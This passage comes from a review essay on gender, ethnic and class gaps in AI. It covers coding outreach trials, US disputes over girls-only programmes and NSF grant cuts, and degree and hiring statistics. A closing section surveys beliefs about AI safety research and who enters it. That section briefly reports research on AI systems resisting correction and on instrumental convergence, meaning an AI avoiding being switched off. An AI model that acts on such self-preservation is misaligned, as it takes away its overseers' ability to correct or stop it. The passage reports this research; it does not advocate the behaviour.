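Cohodes and colleagues attribute the extra degrees mainly to students' choice of university. Students who had been offered a place applied more ambitiously and went to more selective universities, where students are more likely to graduate. Greater interest in the subject does not explain the increase, because at the end of the summer 93% of both groups planned to major in a STEM subject. A survey of interest would not have detected any of the effect, so the flat interest scores at SAILORS don't show that it failed.

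The *Girls Who Code Impact Evaluation Study*, by the American Institutes for Research, compared participants in the 2020 to 2022 online summer programmes of Girls Who Code, an American non-profit, with similar students on the waiting list. Participants were 13.2 percentage points more likely to major in a computing-related field after a two-week live course, and 11.5 points more likely after a self-paced one. Students were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and the study could not account for differences in school marks or motivation.

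Motivation is a particular worry because people choose to apply for these programmes. *Hacking Gender Stereotypes* (Carlana and Fort, 2022) found that girls who apply to coding clubs are more interested in science and technology than other girls at their schools, and see their gender as a greater obstacle to their goals. Applicants may therefore have more to gain from support, but their results are weak evidence of how a programme would affect girls who would never apply.

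### Beliefs, friends, role models and skill

Even a perfect trial of SAILORS would not have shown whether the programme worked by correcting beliefs. The girls changed their minds about who can succeed, but they also learned to program a classifier, met professors and found other girls to ask for help. That last survey item rose by 0.84 points, more than any other. A girl might become more confident about a career in AI because she had made friends who were also planning one, even if her view of the field had not changed.

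The Australian workshops raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Pupils learned where AI is used and how developers train it, and girls became more interested in AI careers. The new knowledge may have caused that interest, or the girls may just have enjoyed a day of games and activities. Asking pupils what they liked doesn't show which explanation is right, because people often don't know why their interests change.

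To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary them independently. They could randomly choose half the students to meet role models and, in a separate draw, half to have a lesson on what AI jobs involve. Comparing the two halves from each draw would show the effect of each cause. By a common rule of thumb, each half needs 16 ÷ *d*² students to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. For a small effect of 0.2, that is 400 students in each half, or 800 in total. SAILORS, with 24 girls a summer, would need about 33 years to reach that number.

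The English trial tested role models and AI lessons separately and found no clear effect of either. In Turin, girls gained skill but kept the same plans, which suggests that skill alone is not always enough to change them. Neither trial supports the idea that briefly correcting children's beliefs will bring many more girls into the field.

### The dispute over programmes for particular groups

Many of these programmes admit only girls or aim mainly at certain ethnic groups, and critics consider this unfair. In the United States, critics cite two laws that apply to institutions receiving federal money. Title IX bans sex discrimination in education, and Title VI bans racial discrimination.

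The economist Mark Perry has filed more of these complaints than almost anyone. The Los Angeles Times article *Women-only STEM college programs under attack for male discrimination* (2019) describes his complaint against the University of California, Davis, and 52 other universities over what he calls "gender apartheid". Davis replied that nearly 100 of its programmes were open to all schoolchildren and only a handful were for girls. Perry answered that this does not justify closing even one to either sex. They disagree about whether fairness applies to each programme or to everything a university offers. The law professor Erin Buzuvis questioned whether the complaints were an attack on Title IX, but even if they were, that would not answer Perry's argument.

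According to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 207*, Perry's complaints against nearly 400 colleges over three years led to nearly 200 federal investigations and more than 100 resolutions. In one case, the Illinois Institute of Technology closed its computing camp for girls rather than admit boys, according to The College Fix's *College cancels girls-only computer camp to resolve federal Title IX investigation*. The closure took a programme away from girls without providing one for boys. The University of Central Oklahoma instead opened its camp to everyone, at least nominally, according to The College Fix's *Public university stops banning males from federally funded program*.

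In 2024, the Equal Protection Project complained to the Education Department about an MIT programme open only to women of colour. Its *Complaint To DOJ Re MIT Womxn Programs* (2025) asks the Justice Department to act over MIT programmes, including a group for women physics graduate students.

A fair objection to selecting by sex alone is that it can exclude students with fewer opportunities. The girls in SAILORS had high marks and other opportunities to study computing, while a boy at a school with no computing teacher could not apply. Selecting by lack of opportunity would meet that objection. The programmes Cohodes and colleagues studied came closer to this because they considered several kinds of disadvantage as well as whether applicants belonged to an underrepresented group.

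Supporters reply that girls may need a setting where they are not outnumbered. The Turin result gives some reason to worry about mixed programmes, but it does not show that a girls-only course would have done better. *Nurturing STEM Talent in School*, a trial registered by Ashraf et al. (2025), tests this directly by randomly assigning girls to single-sex or mixed coding clubs and tracking their school results and choices.

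Since 2025, the dispute has also been about funding. On 18 April that year, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, announced that efforts to broaden participation should not favour some groups over others. It cancelled more than 1,000 grants within a week, and the American Institute of Physics reports that almost half were in science education. *Unraveling federal award terminations* (2026) reports that the total had passed 1,600 projects by 8 July. About 5% belonged to a long-running scheme that supports minority students in science.

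The NSF held that its programmes should "create opportunities for all Americans everywhere". Teachers' and researchers' organisations sued, arguing that Congress had specifically told the agency to widen participation by women, minorities and disabled people (Democracy Forward, 2025). Sixteen states brought a similar case, but on 1 August a judge declined to immediately block the NSF from ending grants (NTD, *Judge Declines to Block National Science Foundation From Ending DEI-Related Grants*, 2025). The organisations lost a similar request in September, though the ruling did not end their case (Doyle, *Trump's NSF wins early legal dispute over canceled grants*, 2025).

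The cancelled grants were worth more than $1 billion, according to the plaintiffs' count reported in Higher Ed Dive, but it is unclear how much of that would have paid for AI outreach, because many of the grants had other purposes. The cuts also make it harder to find out which programmes work, because the NSF funds evaluations as well as outreach and helped pay for the trial by Cohodes and colleagues.

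There is less evidence that companies are withdrawing support. AI4ALL mentions "political headwinds and shifting signals from employers", but it received $2 million in 2025 from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. One organisation's experience can't show whether corporate support has fallen overall, and a well-known charity that began at Stanford may find sponsors more easily than a small local camp.

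## Records of who works in AI, and other explanations for the gaps

Few outreach programmes followed their students into a degree or a job. Degree, publication and employment records cover far more people and show how large the gaps are, but they don't show what anyone believes about AI. The argument that misconceptions help explain the gaps therefore depends partly on how well other explanations fit the same figures.

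### Degrees and university posts

American degree statistics have a code for AI majors, but very few universities use it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* therefore counts every major classed as relevant to AI in a White House report. The index's software group includes AI, computer programming and applied mathematics, so many of the graduates counted will never work on AI. In 2024 women earned 27% of the bachelor's degrees in this group, 36% of the master's degrees and 31% of the doctorates, compared with nearly 60% of all American degrees.

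The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers departments in the United States and Canada that award PhDs in computing. Women earned 25.1% of the computer science bachelor's degrees and 23.6% of the doctorates that these departments awarded in the latest year. Women made up 28.3% of assistant professors but only 20.3% of full professors.

Black, Hispanic and Native American students are underrepresented at every level of AI software degrees, and Asian students are overrepresented. The numbers of Black and Hispanic people are smallest at the highest levels. The departments in the Taulbee Survey awarded computer science doctorates to 537 residents of known ethnicity, of whom 26 were Hispanic and 14 were Black. Three of the 14 were women, according to the Computing Research Association. Black and Hispanic residents each make up about 1.3% of full professors.

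Class is harder to track. In the 59 departments that reported the figure, 26.3% of computing undergraduates received Pell Grants, which the US government gives to students from low-income families. The Computing Research Association compares this with 31.6% for American higher education as a whole. But the national figure covers 5,423 institutions of every kind, so the difference may come mostly from the kind of university that awards PhDs, not from computing. For professors, *Subfield prestige and gender inequality in computing* (2022) used a large faculty survey to help fill in details that employment records lack, such as childhood class.

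Women's representation varies widely by country. In 2023, women earned 12% of bachelor's degrees in information and communication technology in Chile, 24% in the United States and 40% in Sweden, according to the AI Index. Their share of AI authors and inventors in 2025 ranged from 17.5% in Japan to 32.3% in Saudi Arabia. That dataset leaves out China, which produces about three quarters of the world's AI patents.

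### Why estimates of women's share differ

Published estimates of women's share of AI professionals mostly fall between 22% and a third. The 22% figure is also the oldest. *Bridging the Divide* (Vargas-Solar, 2025) takes it from a 2018 World Economic Forum report and cites another source for it as well. Cave and colleagues also used 22% when they compared film with the real workforce.

The Forum's 2018 figure for women's share, which came from profiles on the professional networking site LinkedIn, is at least eight points below LinkedIn's current figure of 30.5% of AI professionals worldwide in 2024. Women's share probably hasn't risen that much, because LinkedIn's current data also show the balance between men and women as mostly flat since 2016. Most of the difference must therefore come from how LinkedIn identifies AI professionals, or from which countries it includes.

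The table shows how much the answer depends on who is counted. WomenTech Network, an organisation for women in technology, collected the figures for new hires and for AI professionals worldwide.

| Who is counted | Place and year | Women | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI professionals on LinkedIn | United States, 2025 | 34.3% | Stanford HAI |
| AI professionals on LinkedIn | Worldwide, 2024 | 30.5% | WomenTech Network |
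| AI authors and inventors | United States, 2025 | 27.7% | Stanford HAI |
| New hires into AI jobs | United States, 2025 | 26% | WomenTech Network |
| New computer science PhDs | US and Canada, 2025 | 23.6% | Computing Research Association |
| Full professors of computing | US and Canada, 2025 | 20.3% | Computing Research Association |

Brazil shows the same thing within one country. Women are 23.4% of its AI professionals on LinkedIn and 19.8% of its AI authors and inventors. At the country's main AI conference, they were 10.6% of first authors in 2025, according to *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026). That study used a language model to guess authors' sex from their first names, and the conference is small enough that the share jumped from 8% in 2022 to 22% in 2023. Over the eleven years it averaged 13.9%, well below the other two figures. Women's share is higher in research on language processing.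 *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) covers 15,337 papers from three leading conferences, where women were 23.2% of first authors and 21.7% of last authors, who usually lead the research group.

Women were 26% of people hired into American AI jobs in 2025 but 50% of those hired into other jobs. If the 34.3% figure for women's share of AI professionals used the same definition of AI work, that share would be about to fall. The definitions may differ, because someone can list AI skills on a profile without having an AI job.

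Most of the long-run trends are flat. In almost every country that Stanford HAI tracks, women's share of AI authors and inventors barely changed between 2010 and 2025. Poleg's plot of the official data shows that women's share of American computer science degrees had recovered from a low of 18% only to the low twenties by 2022. Women's share of senior academic posts has changed more. Among departments that took part in the Taulbee Survey every year, it rose from 16.1% of full professors in 2020 to 20.1% in 2025.

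### Using AI and building it

Women have also been slower than men to use AI. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, analysed official British surveys of about 9,200 adults from 2023 and 2024. About 21% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was wider among people who worried about AI's effects on mental health or the environment.

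The gap between men and women in AI use exceeded 45 percentage points among young, digitally skilled people with strong concerns. The gap across all adults was 5.4 points, so unless women used AI more than men in other groups, this group could include at most about 12% of adults. The surveys also sampled different people each year, so they can't show whether concern keeps women from using AI or whether using it makes people less concerned.

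The gap seems to have narrowed since 2024, at least in the United States. A 2024 study of American households that Stephany and Duszynski cite found that 50% of men and 37% of women had used generative AI. In the Pew survey of February 2026, 50% of men and 47% of women had used chatbots. But the figure for men is the same in both surveys even though AI use grew a great deal between them, so the questions or samples must differ enough to affect the results. Finding out how much of the narrowing is real would require asking similar samples the same question in both years.

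Women make up almost half of American chatbot users, according to Pew, but about a third of AI professionals on LinkedIn and just over a quarter of authors and inventors. A person can use a chatbot every day without learning how to train or test one. Use could still lead to participation later, since people who experiment with AI early may pick up skills that employers want.

### Maths and school courses

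Poor preparation in maths would keep people out of AI whatever they believed about it, but the evidence mostly suggests that women are not less prepared than men. Stephany and Duszynski review research that found little consistent difference between girls' and boys' school results in science and technology subjects, although women reported less confidence than their results justified.

In *Understanding persistent gender gaps in STEM* (2020), Joseph Cimpian, Kim and McDermott followed American pupils into university. Men with weak school results in maths and science chose physics, engineering or computer science about as often as women with strong results, so better maths teaching for girls would not close this gap.

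Beliefs about maths can also matter among people who are good at it. Campus Technology's *Women Lose Ground in IT, Computer Science* (2007) quotes a report stating that women with very high mathematical ability may be more likely than men to think computer science is too difficult. In one study the report mentions, only 2% of high-school calculus students could accurately describe what a computer science student learns. This is close to what one would expect if misconceptions affected who enters AI, but the evidence is almost twenty years old and concerns computing as a whole.

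Access to courses explains little of the gender gap, because girls and boys mostly attend the same schools. It explains less of the racial gap than one might expect. In 2025, about 80% of Black and Hispanic high-school students in the United States attended schools that offered basic computer science, compared with 82% of white students and 91% of Asian students. Native American students had the least access, at 70%. Access varies much more by school size, with 91% of large high schools offering the subject but only 44% of small ones. These figures measure whether a course exists, not how good it is or whether advanced courses follow it.

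Many students also do not take computer science when their school offers it. Every public high school in Maryland teaches the subject, but only 17% of students take it in a given year. The figure is 26% in South Carolina, where students need the subject to graduate. Under this requirement, even students who think computing is not for them have to try it. If misconceptions are a major barrier, states with the requirement should later see a more mixed group choose computing at university. Researchers could check this against degree records.

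### Differences in interests

Another explanation is that men and women, on average, like different kinds of work. The American Institute for Boys and Men, a think tank, finds that the split between men and women across subjects has changed little in fifty years, even as women came to earn more degrees than men. Men are still the majority in engineering and computer science, while women favour psychology, education and health.

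The best-known measurement is *Men and Things, Women and People* (Su, Rounds and Armstrong, 2009), which combined career-interest questionnaires from about 500,000 people. Men preferred working with things and women with people, a large difference (*d* = 0.93). The gap in interest was larger for engineering (1.11) but much smaller for science (0.36) and mathematics (0.34).

Differences of this size could explain all of the gap in AI or only part of it, depending on which subject AI most resembles. Suppose that interest follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, that it alone decides who enters, and that a tenth of men are interested enough to enter. Women would then be about 8% of entrants if the gap in interest were as large as it is for engineering, and about 34% if it were as large as it is for mathematics. Women's actual shares in AI fall between these two figures, mostly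 closer to 34%.

Critics generally dispute where differences in interest come from, not whether they exist. Cheryan and colleagues changed how interested women said they were in computing by changing the objects in a room, and Master and colleagues lowered girls' interest in an activity by telling them that girls liked it less. The records also make it harder to argue that the differences are fixed. Women's share of American computer science degrees halved in less than thirty years, and their share of information technology degrees is more than three times as high in Sweden as in Chile. Neither fact shows that misconceptions are responsible, because pay, admissions rules and degree content also vary over time and between countries.

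Interests are also hard to treat as a competing explanation to misconceptions, because the argument about misconceptions already includes them. In that argument, beliefs change interest, and interest changes who enters the field. Showing that interests explain the entire gap would confirm the second step but leave open whether beliefs change interest.

### Discrimination and departures

In the Taulbee Survey, women accounted for 23.8% of applications to computing PhD programmes, 26.4% of offers and 25.2% of new students. Their share rose slightly after the application stage, when it should have fallen if American universities discriminated heavily against women in admissions. Women also earned 25.0% of the doctorates awarded that year, though those graduates had started years earlier.

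These shares do not rule out discrimination. Women who apply may be better qualified on average than men who apply, in which case fair admissions would accept women at a higher rate. Departments also report separately, so a person who applies to ten of them counts ten times. But the figures show that most of the gap exists before anyone applies for a PhD. Discrimination by schoolteachers or undergraduate lecturers could have caused it, as could the expectation of discrimination later.

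Women make up 28.3% of assistant professors and 20.3% of full professors. Some of this gap may exist because women leave, as West and colleagues argue of the industry. However, most full professors began their careers decades ago, when departments hired fewer women, so the senior ranks would be more male even if nobody had ever left. A single year's headcount can't show how many women left, because measuring departures requires following the same people over time.

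There is a stronger hint of losses during the degree for Black and Hispanic students than for women. Among residents of known ethnicity, Black students make up 8.6% of computer science undergraduates but 5.2% of graduates, and Hispanic students make up 16.5% of undergraduates but 11.8% of graduates. Women's share is about the same among students (24.4%) and graduates (25.1%). Part of the drop for Black and Hispanic students may be because recent intakes are more diverse and have yet to graduate, and the two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same departments. If the rest comes from students dropping out, money, teaching and a sense of belonging deserve at least as much attention as beliefs about AI, because these students had already chosen computing.

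### Visas, location and the cost of computing power

Immigration rules strongly affect which countries supply American AI researchers. People from abroad earned 67% of AI software master's degrees in the United States in 2024 and 55% of the doctorates. New international enrolments at American universities fell by 17% in the 2025–26 academic year, according to NCWIT (2026), an American organisation that promotes women's participation in computing. The net flow of AI authors and inventors into the country fell by 92% between 2022 and 2025 but remained positive.

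Visas explain very little of the gender gap in computer science doctorates. Women earned 23.8% of the doctorates awarded to people from abroad and 24.4% of those awarded to residents. Having fewer foreign students would therefore change the mix of nationalities much more than the balance of men and women.

Location is a similarly limited explanation for the gaps. California, Texas and New York had about a third of American AI job adverts in 2025, but they also have more than a quarter of the population. Men and women live in the same states, so distance could affect the gender gap only if women were less able to move for work. Distance may matter more for the class gap, since moving to an expensive city requires savings.

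Computing power is an obstacle for people who want to train large models outside a rich company or university, but it has become less of an obstacle to smaller projects. The cost of a given amount of computation on graphics chips, which do most AI training, has fallen by more than 99% since 2006. The United States' share of AI projects with some following on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, fell from nearly 80% in 2011 to 32% in 2025. More people can now take part from elsewhere, although the largest models use so much computation that cheaper chips alone don't make training them affordable. Cost may help explain differences between countries, but it probably doesn't explain gaps between men and women in the same laboratory, since they normally use the same machines.

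### The job market in 2025 and 2026

Students considering computer science now have to judge a changing job market as well as the subject itself. The number of students majoring in computer science at American four-year universities fell by 11% between 2024 and 2025. The fall continued in spring 2026 even as total undergraduate numbers rose, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer science enrollment is cooling* (2026). Among bachelor's students who started in the ten most popular fields in autumn 2024, those in computer science were the least likely to continue their studies.

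The Taulbee Survey results are less clear. Departments that reported every year since 2020 had 12.9% fewer new computer science majors in 2025. But the Computing Research Association found a 1.2% rise in new bachelor's majors across a wider group of departments that also includes computer engineering and information degrees. Some students may be moving to related subjects, but this is unlikely to fully explain the fall in computer science, because the Clearinghouse reports falls in nearly all the popular computing majors. Master's programmes shrank most, with total enrolment down by about a quarter. The Computing Research Association names visa problems as one of several likely causes.

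Students have reason to be cautious. By September 2025, employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by almost 20% from its 2022 peak, while employment of older developers grew. The same payroll study found an employment gap of roughly 16% between young workers in the jobs most and least exposed to AI, after allowing for conditions at each firm. This fits the idea that AI is doing work that firms used to give to beginners. But Stanford HAI also reports that between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose less among the workers most exposed to AI (0.3 percentage points) than among the least exposed (0.94 percentage points). The damage therefore seems concentrated among newcomers.

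Meanwhile, demand for AI skills is rising. They appeared in 13.2% of job adverts in the American information sector in 2025, up from 7.8% a year earlier. A student who thinks junior programming jobs are disappearing and another who thinks AI jobs are multiplying may both be right. Neither belief is a misconception, but either could affect whether they study computing.

The adverts also give some support to the belief, common among the students Ojha and colleagues interviewed, that AI work is technical. AI adverts mentioned Python more than any other specialised skill. Machine learning appeared in about 1% of all American job adverts, compared with 0.05% for AI ethics, governance and regulation. AI work does include policy, but a careers lesson that gave policy and programming equal time would misrepresent the jobs on offer.

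So far, women seem to have reacted to the downturn slightly more than men. Women's share of computer science undergraduates in the departments that report every year rose from 20.7% in 2020 to 23.3% in 2024. But in 2025 the number of women fell by 6%, compared with 4.1% for all students, though one year is too little to establish a trend.

Weak entry-level hiring slows workforce change even if new recruits are more diverse. A hypothetical firm has 1,000 employees, a quarter of them women. If it replaces 100 employees at random each year and 35% of the recruits are women, women's share rises by one percentage point in the first year. If it replaces only 50, the share rises by half a point. A successful campaign against misconceptions could therefore take many years to show up in workforce figures.

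### What would single out misconceptions

If misconceptions cause a gap, it should appear when people choose a subject, even among those with similar marks and access to the same courses. The gap should be larger where the false belief is more common, and it should shrink when people learn the truth and nothing else changes. The share of women stays steady from PhD application to PhD degree, which is consistent with the first prediction, but it is equally consistent with a difference in interests or an accurate expectation of being treated badly.

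Comparing neighbouring subjects rules out some other explanations for the gaps. In the Taulbee Survey, women earned 39.8% of bachelor's degrees in information, a field that deals with how people and organisations use data and technology, against 25.1% in computer science. Among residents of known ethnicity, Black students earned 11% of information degrees and 5% of computer science degrees. Visas and location can't explain much of these differences, since the subjects are often taught at the same kinds of university. Misconceptions might explain them, if students wrongly think that only information degrees lead to work with people. But the two degrees also differ in content, and often in how much maths they require, so students may be choosing between them with an accurate idea of both.

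The spread of chatbots since late 2022 has given far more people direct experience of AI. If unfamiliarity was the main thing keeping women out of the field, their share of new entrants should eventually rise. It had not clearly risen by 2025, but a girl who was 14 when ChatGPT came out turned only 17 that year, and using a chatbot corrects few beliefs about what AI jobs involve.

To estimate how much of the gap beliefs explain, researchers would need to measure them before people choose, then follow those people into AI. They could then use this formula:

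share explained = (women's predicted entry rate with men's beliefs − women's actual rate) ÷ (men's actual rate − women's actual rate)

Suppose that 10% of men and 4% of women enter AI, and that 5% of women would enter if they had the same mix of beliefs as men. Beliefs would then explain one sixth of the gap. The 5% estimate would have to account for marks, courses and earlier interest, or it could overstate the effect of beliefs.

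None of the records in this section contain the measurements needed to estimate how much each explanation contributes to the gap within a field. The 36% that Leslie and colleagues' correlation implies for brilliance beliefs describes variation between academic fields, not the gap within any one of them. Master and colleagues came closer by studying individual students, but they measured interest in taking a course, not entry into a career. Stephany and Duszynski measured concern about AI and how it relates to use, and they regard much of that concern as reasonable.

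## Beliefs about AI safety research and who enters it

AI safety is the work of making AI systems reliable and preventing harm from them. Many people associate it with existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes control from it. Some researchers think this association keeps people out of the field. Their claim concerns one specific belief and one fairly small field, so it is a useful test of the wider argument.

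### Whether AI safety means preventing extinction

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that equating AI safety with existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety but approach it from other directions. They also worry that people who doubt the extreme scenarios will resist safety measures in general.

To find out what safety research covers, they searched two databases of academic papers on 1 November 2023. They looked for papers that mention AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term related to building, running or retiring a system. The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117. They removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not present safe AI as a motivation or applied only to a narrow use, which left 383.

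The papers covered eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails on blurred pictures. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that resist correction and, in a few papers, extinction. A later article, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), adds that about two thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete way to reduce a risk.

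These results depend heavily on the search terms and sources. The term "robust" brings in papers by engineers who make classifiers tolerate bad data, some of whom might not say they work in AI safety. The search also left out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, and most papers that had not been peer-reviewed, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. The results show that a lot of published work on safe AI has nothing to do with extinction, but not how many self-described safety researchers do such work.

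The review infers exclusion but does not test for it. It counts papers, so it would miss any researchers who stayed away from the field. The 383 papers are slight evidence against the claim, since most of the researchers who wrote them published on safety without writing about extinction. Exclusion could still happen in funding, hiring or invitations to advise governments, which the review did not measure.

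Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, look instead at how people in the field describe it. They think many safety researchers would agree that the field covers all research aimed at reducing harm from AI. In practice, many researchers and organisations define it as work on catastrophic risks. The AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, says it exists mainly because powerful AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. A newcomer who thinks AI safety is mostly about catastrophe may therefore be right about the community, even though the published engineering work is mostly about other problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini chose their examples to support a philosophical argument, so the examples don't show how common the narrow definition is.

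### The case for putting catastrophe first

People who focus on catastrophic risk reply that they do so because the stakes are so high. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, for example, amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so even a small probability could justify a large share of the field's effort. In May 2023, many leading AI scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

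Which risks deserve priority depends partly on values and partly on contested forecasts, so neither view is a misconception. It is a misconception, however, that only people concerned about extinction can do useful safety work.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that fixes for today's systems will not work on a superintelligent one, and answers that aviation safety also improved step by step, by learning from failures. The comparison is weakest for the risk that most worries her opponents, because nobody could learn from a disaster that killed everyone. She also accepts that talk of extinction can attract attention and money, but thinks it does harm when it crowds out other research.

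*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews the evidence and concludes that the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms is largely unsupported. That conclusion is about public and political attention. A researcher who works on present harms could still feel unwelcome in AI safety, even if those harms get plenty of attention elsewhere.

### What AI experts know about safety research

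Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their knowledge of safety research and their views on risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% responded.

Many respondents did not know the field's basic terms. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard of it but knew nothing more. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Similarly, 58% were this unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A third were as unfamiliar with the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI to reliably pursue human values and interests. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the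 results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

Some of the experts were also unfamiliar with specialist terms from machine learning itself, such as "Markov random fields", which about four in ten did not know. People can also know an idea without knowing its name, as with "hallucination" in the survey of American adults. About half of Field's respondents (51%) agreed that advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation, although most did not know the term for the theory that predicts it.

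Those who knew the terms were somewhat more worried. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, though Field calls the link strong. He suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Scepticism could also plausibly cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find the risks far-fetched have little reason to read about them.

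In an experiment within the survey, each participant read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about powerful technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Their views barely changed. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, which is enough to reliably detect only a very large effect (a *d* of about 0.85). The experiment therefore doesn't support the unfamiliarity explanation, but it doesn't rule it out either.

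Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, probably only eight people, since the published percentages fit a total of 86. Field didn't ask respondents whether they wanted to work on safety, but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field also asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One respondent named the belief that such a catastrophe is impossible and another named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans, so an outreach campaign could not correct both.

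### Who works in AI safety

Estimates of women's share of AI safety researchers depend on how the field is defined, as they do for AI as a whole. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on a survey of about 125 alignment researchers. Most were under 30, and men outnumbered women about nine to one. Just over half called themselves progressive, and only four conservative. Almost all were recruited through LessWrong, so the results may mostly describe that forum's users.

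*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on a broader group of 272 experts, more than half of whom listed failures of governance among their areas of expertise. Women made up 26% of the group. Of the 211 experts whose region is known, 79% were in North America or Europe, three were in Latin America and two were in Africa. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, calls for moving beyond "Western-centric models" of AI safety. The regional figures are consistent with that criticism, but they could also reflect whom the organisers knew to invite.

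The best records of people trying to enter the field come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. It has supported more than 500 people since late 2021, and about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, according to *Applying to MATS*. The table uses counts from MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* and covers applicants whose gender was recorded.

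| MATS intake | Women's share of applicants | Women who met mentors' standard | Men who met mentors' standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 24% | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| 8.0 | 27% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| 9.0 | 29% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 31% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| All four | 29% | 7.8% | 8.2% |

Women and men succeeded at almost the same rate overall, so most of the gap existed before anyone applied. Women's share of applicants in 2026 was higher than their 25% share of computer science bachelor's degrees in the Taulbee Survey, so there is no sign that AI safety deters women more than computing does, although beliefs about AI safety could have caused the gap. The comparison is rough because MATS also has policy tracks that attract people from other subjects, and more than a third of the 2026 applicants had no gender recorded.

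### A PhD, mathematical talent and concern about risk

None of these surveys measured how many people outside the field think it requires a PhD or exceptional mathematical talent. There is better evidence on whether these beliefs are true.

Some AI safety research jobs require a PhD. *AI safety technical research*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, advises, based on experience, that professors need one but many contributors to experimental research are software engineers. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, from MATS, reports that 28% of applicants to its 9.0 intake were at doctoral level, 36% had a master's degree and 35% had a bachelor's. The figures for 2026 add up to only 75%, so the apparent fall in doctorates to 8% that year is probably due to an error or missing answers.

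BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, spoke to more than ten hiring managers for *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers wanted people with a strong record who could lead projects independently, though they did not require years of experience in AI safety. For a research lead, a strong record meant publications and recognised expertise. A graduate who hears that no PhD is needed may therefore underestimate what employers expect. The article also recommends BlueDot Impact's own course, so the organisation has an interest in making the field sound open to newcomers.

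Mathematics matters more in some areas of AI safety research than in others. For its 2026 experimental research track, MATS based 7% of an applicant's score on mathematics. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* compares the official weights with those that best predicted which of 480 finalists the mentors chose. The best predictive weights were 57% for research skills, 23% for mathematics and zero for experience in machine learning engineering. They predicted the choices only slightly better than the official weights, so the exact figures are uncertain. MATS (2026) also found that mathematics counted heavily in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, while mentors working on oversight put more weight on software and soft skills.

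These figures describe whom mentors choose, which may differ from who does good research. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, MATS compared applications with mentors' later ratings of 55 to 67 fellows in each of three intakes. Taken together, the application features it measured, including education, explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, and no single feature was a strong predictor in all three intakes. Only admitted fellows received ratings, so the results don't show how rejected applicants would have done.

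Berg and colleagues asked alignment researchers which single quality makes someone most effective, and how they thought the community would answer. Respondents overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how often their peers would choose high intelligence, and underestimated how much they valued work ethic and collaboration. People already in the field could easily pass this false belief about what it values on to newcomers, with the effects that experiments on brilliance beliefs suggest. The result doesn't show that average ability is enough, because a researcher can consider intelligence essential and still rank work ethic first.

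Career advice may reinforce the belief. A version of the 80,000 Hours guide *AI safety technical research career review* warns that these jobs can be very hard to get and describes "exceptionally talented people" who moved into the field in less than a year. Those examples may be accurate, but they are the most successful cases. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant recalls revising several preconceptions about what mentors want. The applicant interviewed with twelve mentors and got offers from five, an unusual result that makes the account a poor guide to most people's chances.

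The belief that employers expect concern about AI risk is largely accurate. BlueDot Impact's hiring managers wanted people who "care deeply about AI risk", which need not mean extinction, and who could explain why they care. MATS mentors rate fellows on "mission alignment" as well as skill, and references from AI safety organisations helped applicants more than other references did. These hiring and rating practices are more direct evidence for Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's worry than their own review provides. A good engineer who thinks the risks are exaggerated, or who knows nobody in the field, may have a harder time getting in. Employers have a reason for the requirement, since small organisations that can't match technology companies' salaries need staff who care about the work.

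In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), people in the field often criticized the AI safety movement for being too insular and for putting others off with weird or extreme views. These are insiders' impressions, and the sample was not meant to be representative. Testing them would require asking people who considered AI safety but chose something else.

### The argument for other disciplines

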